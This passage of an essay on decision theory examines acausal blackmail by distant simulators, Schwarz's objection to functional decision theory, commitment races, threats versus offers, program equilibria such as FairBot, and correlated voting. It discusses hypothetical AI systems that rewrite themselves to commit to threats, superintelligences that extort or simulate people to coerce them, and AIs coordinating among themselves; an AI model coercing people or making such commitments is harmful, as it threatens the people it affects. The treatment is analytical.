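Yudkowsky could resist this conclusion. In the same post he claims that his theory solves Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you arrive. By then, paying gains you nothing. An agent that took its rescue for granted wouldn't pay, so the driver would leave it in the desert. If timeless decision theory does recommend paying, it must treat the rescue as depending on the agent's output, and then it should treat the blackmailer's letter the same way. But Yudkowsky also admitted at the time that he had no general theory that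 recommended paying in counterfactual mugging, where the agent already knows that the coin has landed against it. It is therefore uncertain what the original theory recommends to someone who has already received a blackmail letter.

The distant simulator is an easier case for timeless decision theory. The original victim receives no letter, so her evidence doesn't rule out worlds where nobody threatens her. She can therefore treat the simulator's behaviour as depending on her policy without contradicting that evidence. If her policy is to refuse, a simulator that checks before it threatens will run one copy of her, see it refuse, and have no reason to run more.

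### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the advice to refuse insane. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is an extremely reliable predictor but not an infallible one, so she might threaten you even if you follow functional decision theory. You are certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because although people who refuse may well receive fewer threats, you have already received one.

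A commenter on his post replied with a dilemma. If the blackmailer is infallible, she never threatens anyone who would refuse, so the situation is impossible. If she is fallible, the situation is possible but rare, and refusers still do better overall. Schwarz answered that he meant a fallible blackmailer. He accepted that purely selfish refusers often do better on average across a population, but denied that this shows which choice is rational.

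Both sides can be right about the facts. Suppose 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers each face a selective blackmailer with an accuracy of 99.9%, and that payment again costs 10 and punishment 1,000. The blackmailers threaten 9,990 payers, who lose 99,900 in total, and 10 refusers, who lose 10,000 in total, or about a tenth as much. Among those threatened, however, each payer loses 10 and each refuser 1,000. Schwarz wants to judge a theory by how well its followers do in the problems they face, no matter how those problems came about. Defenders of functional decision theory also count the problems that its followers avoid.

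Yudkowsky and Soares try to keep their comparison neutral by limiting it to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma itself. They grant that someone could punish followers of any given theory, but say this wouldn't count against the theory. However, they have no formal definition of fairness. A game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a functional agent will punish every functional agent, even though it responds only to behaviour. Schwarz thinks they need a notion of fairness made to suit their theory. A causal decision theorist could also call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the player can't affect.

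Another defender argued that you can't assume you are the real victim. You might be the hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer considers when she makes her prediction, and which one you are depends on your decision. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defence is more convincing if the blackmailer predicts by running simulations. Then the person who sees the letter may really be a simulation, who can spare the real person the threat by refusing. A causal agent who cared enough about the real person would then refuse too. But nothing in Schwarz's example suggests that the blackmailer uses simulations, and if she predicts by studying your past behaviour, this defence doesn't apply.

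Schwarz also describes a case in which linked choices seem to hurt a functional agent. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, you would probably never have been born, so it recommends that you have them. Schwarz says that followers of the theory have much worse lives in this case than causal agents do. The commenter replied that the story can't be consistent all the way back, because your father would have needed a father who made himself miserable for the same reason, and so on. But Schwarz had claimed only that your father probably followed the theory, and he saw no statistical sense in which its followers do better here.

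People can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. Schwarz points out that blackmailers would also tend to avoid a vengeful causal agent, which would rather ruin a blackmailer than give in. With our numbers, its satisfaction at refusing would have to be worth more than 990, the difference between the punishment and the payment. If a blackmailer threatened it anyway, it would not regret refusing. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others, which would also cooperate with its twin. Schwarz later grouped functional decision theory with other theories, such as Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, on which agents should choose acts by considering what agents who do well are disposed to do.

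I don't think either side can settle the matter by appealing to cases like these, and Schwarz says much the same about his own example. But his objection is much weaker against refusing a distant simulator, because it relies on the victim knowing that she has received a threat. In the acausal scenario, the original victim has received nothing, so she doesn't know whether anyone is blackmailing her. An exact copy knows only what the original knows, so it doesn't know whether a threat has been made either.

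### Commitment races

The case for refusing assumes that the blackmailer discovers the victim's policy and then decides whether to threaten her. It could instead resolve to threaten everyone and punish every refusal, without checking. Suppose that it costs the blackmailer 1 to carry out a punishment. The results for the two sides are then:

| | Blackmailer threatens only predicted payers | Blackmailer threatens everyone |
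|---|---|---|
| Victim's policy is to pay | victim −10, blackmailer +10 | victim −10, blackmailer +10 |
| Victim's policy is to refuse | victim 0, blackmailer 0 | victim −1,000, blackmailer −1 |

If the victim fixes her policy and the blackmailer responds to it, she should refuse, because the blackmailer would rather have 0 than −1. If the blackmailer fixes its policy and the victim responds, it should threaten everyone, because she would rather lose 10 than 1,000. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. Each side would prefer to fix its policy and have the other respond.

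Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a general danger. His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo is concerned with agents that look only at the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. They therefore have a reason to commit early, before thinking carefully about what they are committing to. He worries most about AI systems that can rewrite their own code, since they could bind themselves far more firmly than people can.

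The two agents never make contact and may live billions of years apart, so it isn't obvious what "early" means. *The Commitment Races problem* notes that the order in question is not clock time. A commitment comes first if the other agent, through its own reasoning, learns of it before settling its own policy. A simulator in the remote future could be first in this sense if its victim worked out what it would do and then decided how to respond. The victim could be first if she resolved never to pay before thinking about simulators at all, and the simulator took her resolution as given. Adopting updateless decision theory is like making many commitments at once, so agents in a race have an incentive to adopt it quickly.

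People arguing about Roko's post disagreed over whether commitment means anything between agents who can't communicate. Some said that such agents just have the policies they have, and that a refuser can infer that nobody will threaten her. Others replied that the AI only has to fix its policy before it knows hers. It will then punish her even though it gains nothing, and because people can foresee this, fewer of them will refuse. But the victim can likewise resolve to refuse before she knows the AI's policy. The scenario doesn't specify which of them is responding to the other, so it doesn't determine whether the victim should pay.

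A blackmailer that never checks also takes a risk. With the figures in the table, it gains 10 from each victim who pays and loses 1 on each who refuses, so it profits only if more than one in eleven pay. Suppose that 5% of victims always pay, and that another 30% pay only if they believe the blackmailer will punish them regardless of their policy. A blackmailer that threatens only predicted payers earns an average of 0.5 per victim. One that threatens everyone earns 3.5 in payments and spends 0.65 on punishments, which leaves 2.85. If that 30% refused as well, it would lose 0.45 per victim. The more victims refuse unconditionally, the less reason blackmailers have to commit without checking, so the fraction f of indiscriminate blackmailers depends partly on how victims respond to them.

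Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid these races by not rewarding anyone for committing first. He has in mind the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks an even split is fair, and the proposer demands $6. The responder can accept with probability slightly below five sixths. The proposer's expected gain is then just under $5, so she would have done better by asking for $5, and committing to the higher demand in advance wouldn't have helped her.

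Critics answer that this works only on opponents who adjust to the responder. An opponent might punish the responder for having the wrong idea of fairness, hoping that the responder will adjust instead. Which approach does better depends on what other agents are like, and an agent may have to choose before it knows. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, is more optimistic. In its example, a superintelligence that wants only paperclips carries out threats only against civilisations that haven't committed to retaliating, since attacking the others would leave it with fewer paperclips. But the post concedes that this solution is incomplete, because whichever side commits before looking at the other seems to gain too much.

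### Threats and offers

A policy of rejecting every demand would also rule out beneficial exchanges, including the acausal trade in poems and proofs. Yudkowsky's advice was to accept every beneficial trade and ignore every attempt at blackmail. To follow it, an agent must distinguish the two, but in both cases another agent makes its behaviour depend on the first agent's.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare your options with what would have happened otherwise, called the baseline. The other agent has made an offer if it gives you at least one option that is better than the baseline, and a threat if it leaves you only worse options and prefers that you take one of them. A kidnapper who demands a ransom leaves you worse off than the baseline, but a baker who won't hand over bread until you pay leaves you no worse off than if he had never opened his shop.

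It is hard to decide what "otherwise" means. It might mean that the other agent didn't exist, or that it existed but had no way of influencing you. It can't mean that the agent never contacted you, because in the acausal case it never does. Suppose that a landowner upstream plans to build a dam that will cost you 1,000 in lost water, and says he will drop the plan for 10. If he wants the electricity and would build the dam even if no proposal could reach you, he is offering to sell you something you want. If the dam is useless to him and he drew up the plans only to make you pay, he is threatening you. He uses the same words in both cases, and both leave you worse off than if he didn't exist, so only the baseline in which he exists but can't influence you distinguishes the offer from the threat.

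An agent that chooses policies can handle the dam without deciding whether to call the proposal blackmail. It compares a, the chance that an agent who pays will face the problem, with b, the chance that an agent who refuses will. A landowner who wants electricity plans his dam whoever lives downstream, so a and b are equal, and it makes sense to pay 10 to save 1,000. An extortioner plans dams only above people who will pay, so b is close to zero and refusing is better. On this approach, "blackmail" is roughly our name for a demand that a policy of refusing would have made less likely. The agent still has to judge which kind of landowner it faces, and an extortioner has good reason to pretend he wants electricity.

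Kokotajlo gives an example that the baseline doesn't resolve. Two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they end up at war because they use different standards of fairness. One standard is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. For instance, suppose Anne and Ben can produce 12 units of something if they cooperate and nothing if they don't. Anne can use all 12, but Ben can use only 6. The Nash solution gives them 6 each, for a product of 36. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Anne 8 and Ben 4, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

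If Anne insists on 8 and Ben insists on 6, each is still proposing something better for the other than no deal, so both are making offers relative to that baseline. But by each one's own standard of fairness, the other is committing extortion. If they only walk away, they lose the 12 units. If they have also committed to punishing extortion, they will fight, each believing they are resisting blackmail. A rule against giving in to threats doesn't help them, because they disagree about who is making the threat.

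The distant simulator is easier to classify. It is making a threat, because it wouldn't punish the copies if doing so couldn't influence the original.

### What the theory recommends to the distant simulator's victim

The victim of a distant simulator has a further reason to refuse. She only infers the threat and can't tell whether anybody is making it, so she would have to pay either way, whereas someone blackmailed by letter pays only when a letter arrives. Let c be her credence that the blackmailer exists, and let f now be the probability that, if it does, it will copy and punish her even though her policy is to refuse. If the number of copies doesn't affect her credence, her expected loss is about 1,000cf if she refuses and 10 if she pays, so she should refuse unless cf exceeds 1%. Even if she thought there was a 20% chance that the blackmailer existed and a 4% chance that it would ignore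 her policy, her expected loss from refusing would be only 8.

If every instance counts equally, the result depends on the number of copies. With a credence of one in a million and 999,999 copies, refusing had an expected cost of 500 when the blackmailer punished refusers regardless. If there is only a 1% chance that it would do so, the expected cost falls to about 9.9, just below the cost of paying. (This figure leaves out the one unharmed copy that a selective blackmailer runs to make its prediction.) But the expected cost rises with the number of copies, reaching almost 1,000 with a trillion copies, even if f is 1%. The refusal argument therefore fails for an agent who lets the number of copies raise her credence without limit.

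Timeless decision theory doesn't tell its followers to pay every blackmailer they can imagine. If a blackmailer predicts well and threatens only those it expects to pay, the theory gives them a reason to refuse that causal decision theory lacks. It can still recommend paying when a blackmailer is likely enough to punish refusers whatever their policy. Causal decision theory would also tell a self-interested victim to pay if she might be a copy, so this advice is peculiar to the timeless theory only when she pays for her copies' sake. Whether the advice is absurd depends less on the payment than on whether she could have good reason to believe in such a blackmailer.

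## Whether the two parties can know enough about each other

The victim of a distant simulator has to work out for herself what the threat and the demand are. She must also be convinced that the simulator will punish her copies if she refuses and spare them if she complies. The simulator must know her mind well enough to copy it. It must also know that she has identified the demand correctly, because a threat that has never occurred to her can't change what she does.

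### How the victim would learn the demand

The commenter who told the story of TOM and EGBERT kept asking how TOM would find out what EGBERT wants. EGBERT can't send a message to TOM on Earth, and a simulated TOM that received one would no longer be an exact copy. That simulation would face ordinary coercion, and its obedience would have no bearing on what TOM does on Earth, because an agent can have a policy of obeying such messages when they arrive and carrying on as usual when they don't.

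The best answer to this dilemma is that the victim could deduce the demand. She and her copies have the same evidence, so they can make any deduction she can. She would first list the kinds of agent that might exist in other worlds and estimate how likely each is to simulate people like her. Then she would have to work out what each kind wants from a world it can't reach, and which of her possible acts would bring that about. A LessWrong user who was worried about such threats argued that the demands wouldn't be random, because agents with very different final goals tend to need the same means, such as resources and security. AI researchers call these convergent instrumental goals.

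This doesn't help the victim much. A distant agent can't collect resources from Earth, so it has no use for them as means. It can only want Earth to contain more of what it values for its own sake, and agents with different final goals disagree about what that is. The worried user suggested that the agent might want people to build an AI that shares its values, but the victim would have to know those values first. Another suggestion was that it might want her to order chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla, because of some long chain of effects on future technology. The user thought the details were irrelevant and that merely understanding how such threats work put a person in danger.

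The blackmailer benefits only if its victims are likely enough to guess what it wants. Suppose, as before, that it gains 10 whenever a victim does what it wants and loses 1 whenever it punishes one. Suppose also that every victim tries to comply and has a probability g of guessing the demand correctly. The blackmailer then gains an average of 10g − (1 − g) per victim, which is positive only when g exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. With a hundred equally likely demands, it would lose an average of 0.89 per victim. The victim would have little reason to guess, either. If she loses 10 by complying and 1,000 by being punished, a 1% chance of guessing correctly only lets her break even, and that assumes she is certain that a wrong guess will lead to punishment.

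### Predicting an agent that is predicting you

A victim who knew the demand would still need to know how the blackmailer's behaviour depends on hers, and the blackmailer's behaviour depends on its prediction of what she will do. If each side tries to find out by running a full simulation of the other, the victim's simulation of the blackmailer contains a simulation of the victim, which contains another simulation of the blackmailer, and so on, so none of the simulations ever finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes this regress for computer programs that read each other's source code before they play. The regress doesn't arise if only one side simulates the other. The blackmailer could simulate the victim in full while she relies on a rough idea of the blackmailer, but the threat then works only if her rough idea is accurate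 enough.

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, told Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that programs which simulate each other can avoid an infinite regress by sometimes acting without simulating. Each program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. If the probability is 5%, the chain of simulations contains twenty programs on average. The drawback is that such a program cooperates 5% of the time even with an opponent that always defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a game in which two programs of this kind can't sustain a certain outcome, although the players can reach it if one of them submits a program that always makes the same move. A fixed move is also the easiest kind to predict, so a victim who never pays is far easier for a blackmailer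 to predict than one who pays only under elaborate conditions.

The alternative is to prove things about the other program without running it. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so it looks as if both will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got this wrong at first, as he did himself. In fact both programs cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It applies to any system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic: if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The argument for the two FairBots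 goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of P, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates. Each will then cooperate, so P will be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

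Neither program has to run the other, and they can be written in different programming languages. FairBot is also "unexploitable", meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as the axioms prove only true statements. Critch showed that programs with limited resources can cooperate in the same way. Both defect if they search only for very short proofs, but cooperate once they can search for long enough ones.

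The same logic can produce blackmail. Suppose that the victim pays if she can prove that the blackmailer has a policy of punishing refusal, and that the blackmailer adopts this policy if it can prove that she will pay. If there were a proof that she pays and that it has the policy, she would pay and it would adopt the policy. By the steps above, such a proof exists, so she pays. If she had instead refused regardless of what she could prove, the blackmailer would have found no proof that she would pay and would not have adopted the policy. Oesterheld makes a related point about the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two programs each defect when they find a proof that the other will defect, both will find one. Proofs remove the regress, but the outcome still depends on the policies the two sides start with.

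A human victim would be reasoning with probabilities, which the method doesn't adapt well to. *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes cooperation based on Löb's theorem as very fragile, because it can depend on exactly which axioms each side uses, even when both sides are confident in both sets. Löb's theorem also has no obvious counterpart for uncertain beliefs. A system of axioms can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only if it can prove the statement itself. A person, however, can be confident that her probability estimate is accurate while thinking the event very unlikely.

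A related result called Payor's lemma may adapt better. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it with a group of people. Call the group trustworthy if its members will cooperate once the group has verified that they will. Suppose it is provable that the members will cooperate if the group verifies that it is trustworthy. The lemma then shows that they do cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses the lemma to prove, in about six lines of logic, that a group can cooperate without being open to exploitation. A proof that starts by deriving Löb's theorem takes about eighteen lines. But *Comparing Payor & Löb* leaves open how an agent with uncertain beliefs could use the lemma to make decisions.

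### Agreements that nobody can enforce

The critic who attacked these ideas on LessWrong in 2010 held that neither party to an acausal exchange can enforce, threaten or guarantee anything. Two agents in different worlds might each simulate the other and act on the result, but the critic compared this to a *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people. The agents would need to have the same eccentric values or make the same mistakes in logic. The critic added that the simulator has all the power. If it doesn't like what the simulated person offers, it can switch to a slightly different, more accommodating version of her.

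Defenders of the newer theories reply that correlation can take the place of enforcement. According to LessWrong, two agents can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without outside enforcement because each takes into account a correlation that neither decision causes. Someone playing against her exact copy doesn't need to threaten it, because neither can defect alone. A commenter also reminded the critic that programs already existed that cooperate with each other and can't be cheated.

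If the critic claimed that no agent can ever have a guarantee without enforcement, FairBot is a counterexample. But FairBot can read its opponent's code because the rules of the game provide it. Someone dealing with a simulator in another universe doesn't have its code, and needs another way to learn how it will behave.

Everyday cooperation isn't much evidence that acausal deals work. *"Fully" acausal trade* distinguishes a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy in the next room from one against a copy in the next universe. Players in adjoining rooms can meet afterwards, and a commenter thought their future dealings would mostly determine what they did. If two relatives cooperate, they may be reasoning alike, or they may just want to stay on good terms. A distant simulator and the victim it simulates will never have any dealings, so they can rely only on the correlation between their decisions.

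The critic's point about switching to another copy is more of a problem for trade than for blackmail. A trader can look for the version of you who will write the most poems for the fewest proofs, which leaves you without a deal. But a blackmailer who replaces your copy with a more accommodating one loses its influence over you, because it cares about the copy's obedience only if you, the original, would make the same choice. A copy who gives in when you would refuse may have a different original somewhere, but the blackmailer would then be threatening that original instead of you.

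### Whether a human is worth threatening

Even if a distant agent could simulate a human perfectly, the human might not know enough about the agent to be worth punishing. In the 2014 comments that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky points out that a blackmailer would much rather have its victim believe the threat than use resources to carry it out. Similarly, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma does best if the other player cooperates because she expects him to, and he defects. A blackmailer therefore has a reason to punish only if its victim can tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough to tell the difference.

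Suppose a blackmailer gains 10 from each payment and loses 1 for each punishment, and 30% of victims pay whether or not the blackmailer really punishes anyone, because they can't tell. Punishing the other 70% would cost the blackmailer an average of 0.7 per victim and bring in nothing extra. It would be worthwhile only if victims could detect the policy and more than 36.4% of them paid as a result.

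Another LessWrong reader asked why an AI wouldn't carry out its threats if that made people even slightly more likely to cooperate. With these figures, a modest increase would make carrying them out worthwhile, but a very slight one wouldn't. It is hard to see, though, how punishment in a place the victim can't observe could affect what she does. It could do so only if her picture of the agent were accurate enough that it would be different if the agent were bluffing.

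Bluffing can work even when players have some access to each other's code. Oesterheld recalled an early Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained the words and defected anyway. A person who imagines a superintelligence has even less information about it than those programs had about their opponents.

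Critch calls reading another player's source code an extreme scenario for two humans but trivial for computer systems. Oesterheld questions how many programs anyone could prove things about in practice. He and Filan both treat the proofs as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about another agent, but Filan isn't sure that the results would still hold if such beliefs replaced the proofs. Human institutions come a little closer to mutual transparency. A government has a constitution and published laws, and a terrorist can learn of its rule against negotiating with terrorists before he takes a hostage. Nobody has comparable information about an agent in another universe.

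Some people worry about a less capable blackmailer. The user who suggested the ice cream demand imagined an alien, or a human elsewhere, who has an obedient superintelligence to run the simulations. Such a mind would be easier to model than the superintelligence. But we have no evidence about what aliens are like, and we often fail to predict people we know well. The victim would also have to model how the alien reacts to what it sees of her. She could instead rely on a general argument, for instance that any agent able to gain by threatening her would do so, but an agent that only bluffs would fit that argument just as well.

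These reasons don't reassure everyone. A LessWrong moderator writes that about once a month, a new user arrives worried about Roko's basilisk or something similar. Explanations rarely satisfy these users, who tend to look for an exception that nobody has addressed. The moderator recommends sleep, exercise and time with friends, and perhaps a therapist if the worry persists, but admits not knowing what works. The moderator also knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion.

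### Deals between more capable agents

Yudkowsky thought that two AI agents might be able to cooperate with confidence if they knew each other well enough and badly wanted to. He didn't see why anyone would make the same effort to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. A commenter on LessWrong agreed that neither trade nor extortion is likely to work between humans and AIs, but worried about what would happen once advanced AI existed, because the argument that humans know too little would no longer apply. The commenter wanted AI systems whose grasp of philosophy improves as fast as their other abilities, so that they could correct their users' mistakes about such questions.

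Critch is less worried. In 2023 he wrote that he knew of no powerful danger in thinking about acausal trade that survives clear reasoning. He argues that stories about distant simulators focus on the wrong kind of interaction. Capable agents would rarely need to simulate each other, because they could reach agreement much more efficiently with proofs and general arguments. They would also do better to provide what a great many agents would value, and benefit from all of them at once, than to deal with one partner at a time. They could also help decide which norms the whole group follows, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade.

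He calls the result acausal normalcy and thinks moral philosophers already do something like the reasoning it requires. An agent asks whether agents would support a norm if they reflected on whether to support it. He compares this apparent circularity to the condition in Payor's lemma, which refers to itself but still leads to a conclusion in a few steps. His main example is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or a national border. The same norm would require aliens to get our consent before they visit Earth or send copies of themselves into our part of the universe. An agent that copied people to coerce them would presumably violate a norm of this kind.

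Critch doesn't argue in detail that distant agents would value boundaries, and he accepts that norms don't enforce themselves. People often treat one another badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and follow such norms automatically. One commenter objected that agents may have few partners if they cooperate only with those whose decisions they can prove are linked to their own. Another suggested that more powerful agents gain less from cooperating, though they might still cooperate if they aren't sure they are stronger than the others.

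## Voting as a choice shared with people who reason alike

Voters in one country know far more about each other than anyone can know about a simulator in another universe. They hear about the same candidates, argue over the same issues and face the same weather on election day. If people can in effect make a choice together without communicating, an election is one of the likelier places for it to happen.

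The phrase "acausal democracy" has no settled definition. It can refer to real voters whose choices are correlated because they reason alike, or to a system that appoints officials by predicting how people will later vote on them. It can also refer to the idea that any decision is a vote among the people you might turn out to be. *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, for instance, reinterprets decision rules as voting rules for an agent's possible future selves.

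Nobody seems to have published an objection to timeless decision theory under the name "acausal democracy." The blogger Scott Alexander uses the phrase in *Slightly Skew Systems Of Government*, but to describe an imaginary country's constitution. The closest thing to an objection comes from the critic who attacked acausal exchange on LessWrong in 2010. The critic suspected that the theory's supporters hoped to justify a list of doubtful ideas at once, including democracy ("(and even democracy?!)"), and thought that explaining why people vote didn't require a new decision theory.

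### One vote or many

The critic was reacting to a comment under Shulman's *Politics as charity* (2010), a LessWrong post that begins with the example of Jane, who loves imported cheese. A ballot initiative to raise dairy tariffs would cost her $20,000. She estimates a one-in-a-million chance that her vote will decide the result, so voting, which would take an hour, is worth two cents to her. Jane follows causal decision theory, so she has no reason to vote, a problem political scientists call the paradox of voting.

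Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the site's discussions of decision theory, replied that the one-in-a-million figure rests on a confusion. He wrote that because voters' decisions are correlated, you are "not only casting one vote with your decision, but many votes simultaneously".

Another commenter imagined Jane in a club of 10,000 cheese lovers. If they vote as a bloc, their chance of deciding the result is one in a hundred, and the bloc's vote is worth $200 to each member. The commenter expected the club to use ordinary organisation, such as car pools, to stop members from leaving the effort to others. On Nesov's view, Jane might not need the club. If 10,000 people on her side reason exactly as she does, she should compare all of them voting with all of them staying at home, and voting is then worth an hour of her time.

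This works only because Jane is thinking of herself. Another reader pointed out that the people she is linked with each spend an hour voting too. Suppose an altruist thinks the right result is worth $10 million to the country and values everyone's hour at $20. A single vote has an expected benefit of $10 and costs $20. Ten thousand votes have an expected benefit of $100,000 and cost $200,000, so the altruist should stay at home either way. The answer can change if the chance of success grows faster than the number of votes. If her side expects to lose by about 5,000, one more vote is almost certainly useless, but 10,000 more would probably win.

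The critic found Nesov's claim baffling, arguing that other people's decisions come from causes inside their own brains and that what happens in your brain doesn't affect them. At most, the critic held, your choice gives you very limited evidence about what similar people may decide.

The critic is right that no voter's private decision causes anyone else's, but Nesov didn't need it to. The screens in Mongolia and on Neptune show the same number without either affecting the other. Nor is weak evidence about each person enough to dismiss him, because there are so many people. Let N be the number of other supporters of your side, and let d be the difference between the probability that a given supporter votes if you do and the probability if you don't. Let N′ and d′ be the same quantities for your opponents. Your side's expected gain when you vote is then

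1 + Nd − N′d′

With 10 million supporters, a d of just one in 10,000 adds 1,000 votes. Causal decision theory counts only the 1.

The size of d depends on what you already know. Suppose you know nothing about turnout among your side's supporters and regard every rate as equally likely. You should then give the next supporter a two-thirds chance of voting if you vote and a one-third chance if you don't, so d is 1/3. If you have already seen whether n of them voted, d falls to 1/(n + 3). Evidence equivalent to 10,000 observations reduces d to about one in 10,000, which still leaves the 1,000 extra votes. The effect shrinks to a single extra vote only when the evidence is equivalent to about 10 million observations.

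These calculations are evidential, meaning they show what an agent would learn from her own vote. But a timeless agent wants to know how much of the correlation comes from reasoning she shares with the other voters.

### What two voters must share

Voters' choices are correlated partly for reasons outside their control. Rain keeps people at home, and people of the same age in the same town saw the same advertisements. A timeless agent ignores these correlations, just as she ignores the gene when she decides whether to chew gum, because setting the output of her reasoning to "vote" doesn't stop the rain. She should count a voter as sharing her choice only if that voter uses the same reasoning she does.

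The people who reason like a voter needn't be copies of her. *Notes on can you control the past* points out that cooperation with another person requires only that both run the same decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind. Sharing an algorithm is also the only kind of duplication people encounter in real life.

Even so, one choice settles how two people vote only if they use the same decision procedure, their circumstances don't differ in any way the procedure responds to, and the procedure actually determines what each of them does. Suppose two supporters of the same candidate each vote if the result seems worth the walk. If one lives next door to the polling station and the other lives ten miles away, the same procedure can lead one to vote and the other to stay home. Now suppose two neighbours both vote, one after careful thought and the other from habit. If the first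 had decided not to vote, the second would have voted anyway.

A commenter in Shulman's thread asked whether a believer in timeless decision theory is linked with people who have never heard of it. The commenter's example was new grass outside an apartment block, which will survive a few people taking a short cut but not everybody. If one resident keeps off the grass because of timeless decision theory, the question is whether that settles what the other residents do. Someone replied that Gary Drescher, who discusses such links in his book *Good and Real*, seemed to think it could, and that Yudkowsky was more sceptical.

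The sceptics have a good argument that if your reasoning includes the step "multiply the benefit by the number of people who reason as I do", then only people who take that step reason as you do, and hardly anyone takes it. Nesov answers that shared reasons can be abstract and simple. You may be deciding only whether to let bad weather put you off, and many people decide that in much the same way. But nothing in the theory fixes how abstractly you should describe your own reasoning, and the description determines whether you are choosing for yourself or for a million people. One of Shulman's readers asked what a follower of the theory should do in practice, and whether that meant looking up the voters' source code and somehow emulating it.

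Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that the links between people's decisions matter much. He guesses that the group a person decides for is usually tiny, "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". People don't follow clean decision theories, he says, and they differ in their attitudes to risk, ethical beliefs and opinions of other people's intentions. He doesn't endorse applying his own theory to such choices, and in practice relies on a mixture including ordinary game theory and common sense. If he is right, a timeless agent will usually vote or stay at home for the same reasons as a causal one, and Jane's vote is again worth about two cents.

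### When opponents think alike too

Even a strong link between your decision and other people's may not help your side. Another commenter asked Nesov whether his decision was as likely to bring out his opponents as his supporters. Suppose a Democrat is deciding whether to go out and vote in the rain. If he goes, perhaps 1,000 Democrats, himself included, and 1,000 Republicans all go. If he doesn't, they all stay at home. The net effect is zero in both cases, so he has no reason to get wet.

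Nesov answered that an exact balance would be a strange coincidence, and others added that a Democrat is likely to resemble Democrats more than Republicans. If a Democrat's decision to vote is shared by 1,100 Democrats and 900 Republicans, his side gains 200 votes. In general, if n voters share his choice and a fraction s of them are on his side, the gain is n(2s − 1). With 2,000 such voters, his side gains 40 votes if s is 51% but loses 200 if s is 45%. He therefore needs some reason to think that s is above one half. If he thinks that 1,100 against 900 and 900 against 1,100 are equally likely, his expected effect is zero, although his side will actually gain or lose 200 votes.

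The value of s depends on why he is hesitating. Supporters of both parties dislike rain, but one commenter suggested that he is really asking something more like "Does Obama inspire me enough to deal with the bad weather?", which Republicans aren't asking themselves. Staying at home for lack of enthusiasm leaves the election to people with stronger feelings, which helps a candidate with a small, keen following. Another commenter, who had missed the registration deadline through procrastination and disorganisation, felt guilty about the defeat of Proposition 19, a proposal to legalise marijuana in California. Others on the same side had probably failed to register for the same reason.

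If everybody's choices were linked, most people could stay at home. One commenter suggested that if all eligible voters used updateless decision theory, and all knew this, each might vote with some small probability, perhaps below 10%, and the result would almost certainly be the same as with full turnout. The commenter admitted to having no derivation, but a simple calculation supports the claim about the result. If 52 million people prefer one candidate and 48 million the other, and each votes with a probability of 1%, the expected count is 520,000 to 480,000, and about 99 million people stay at home. Chance typically moves the gap of 40,000 by only about 1,000, so the more popular candidate is practically certain to win. If the country were split 50.1% to 49.9%, the less popular candidate would win about 2% of the time.

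The arrangement is stable only if voters' decisions are linked across both camps. If each camp's members reason like one another but not like their opponents, the smaller camp can raise each member's probability of voting to 1.1% and win by 528,000 to 520,000. The larger camp then has a reason to respond, and turnout climbs again. The commenter who made the suggestion also thought it plausible that, in a real election, one person's decision to vote raises the expected number of votes by only about one.

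### Recent arguments for and against

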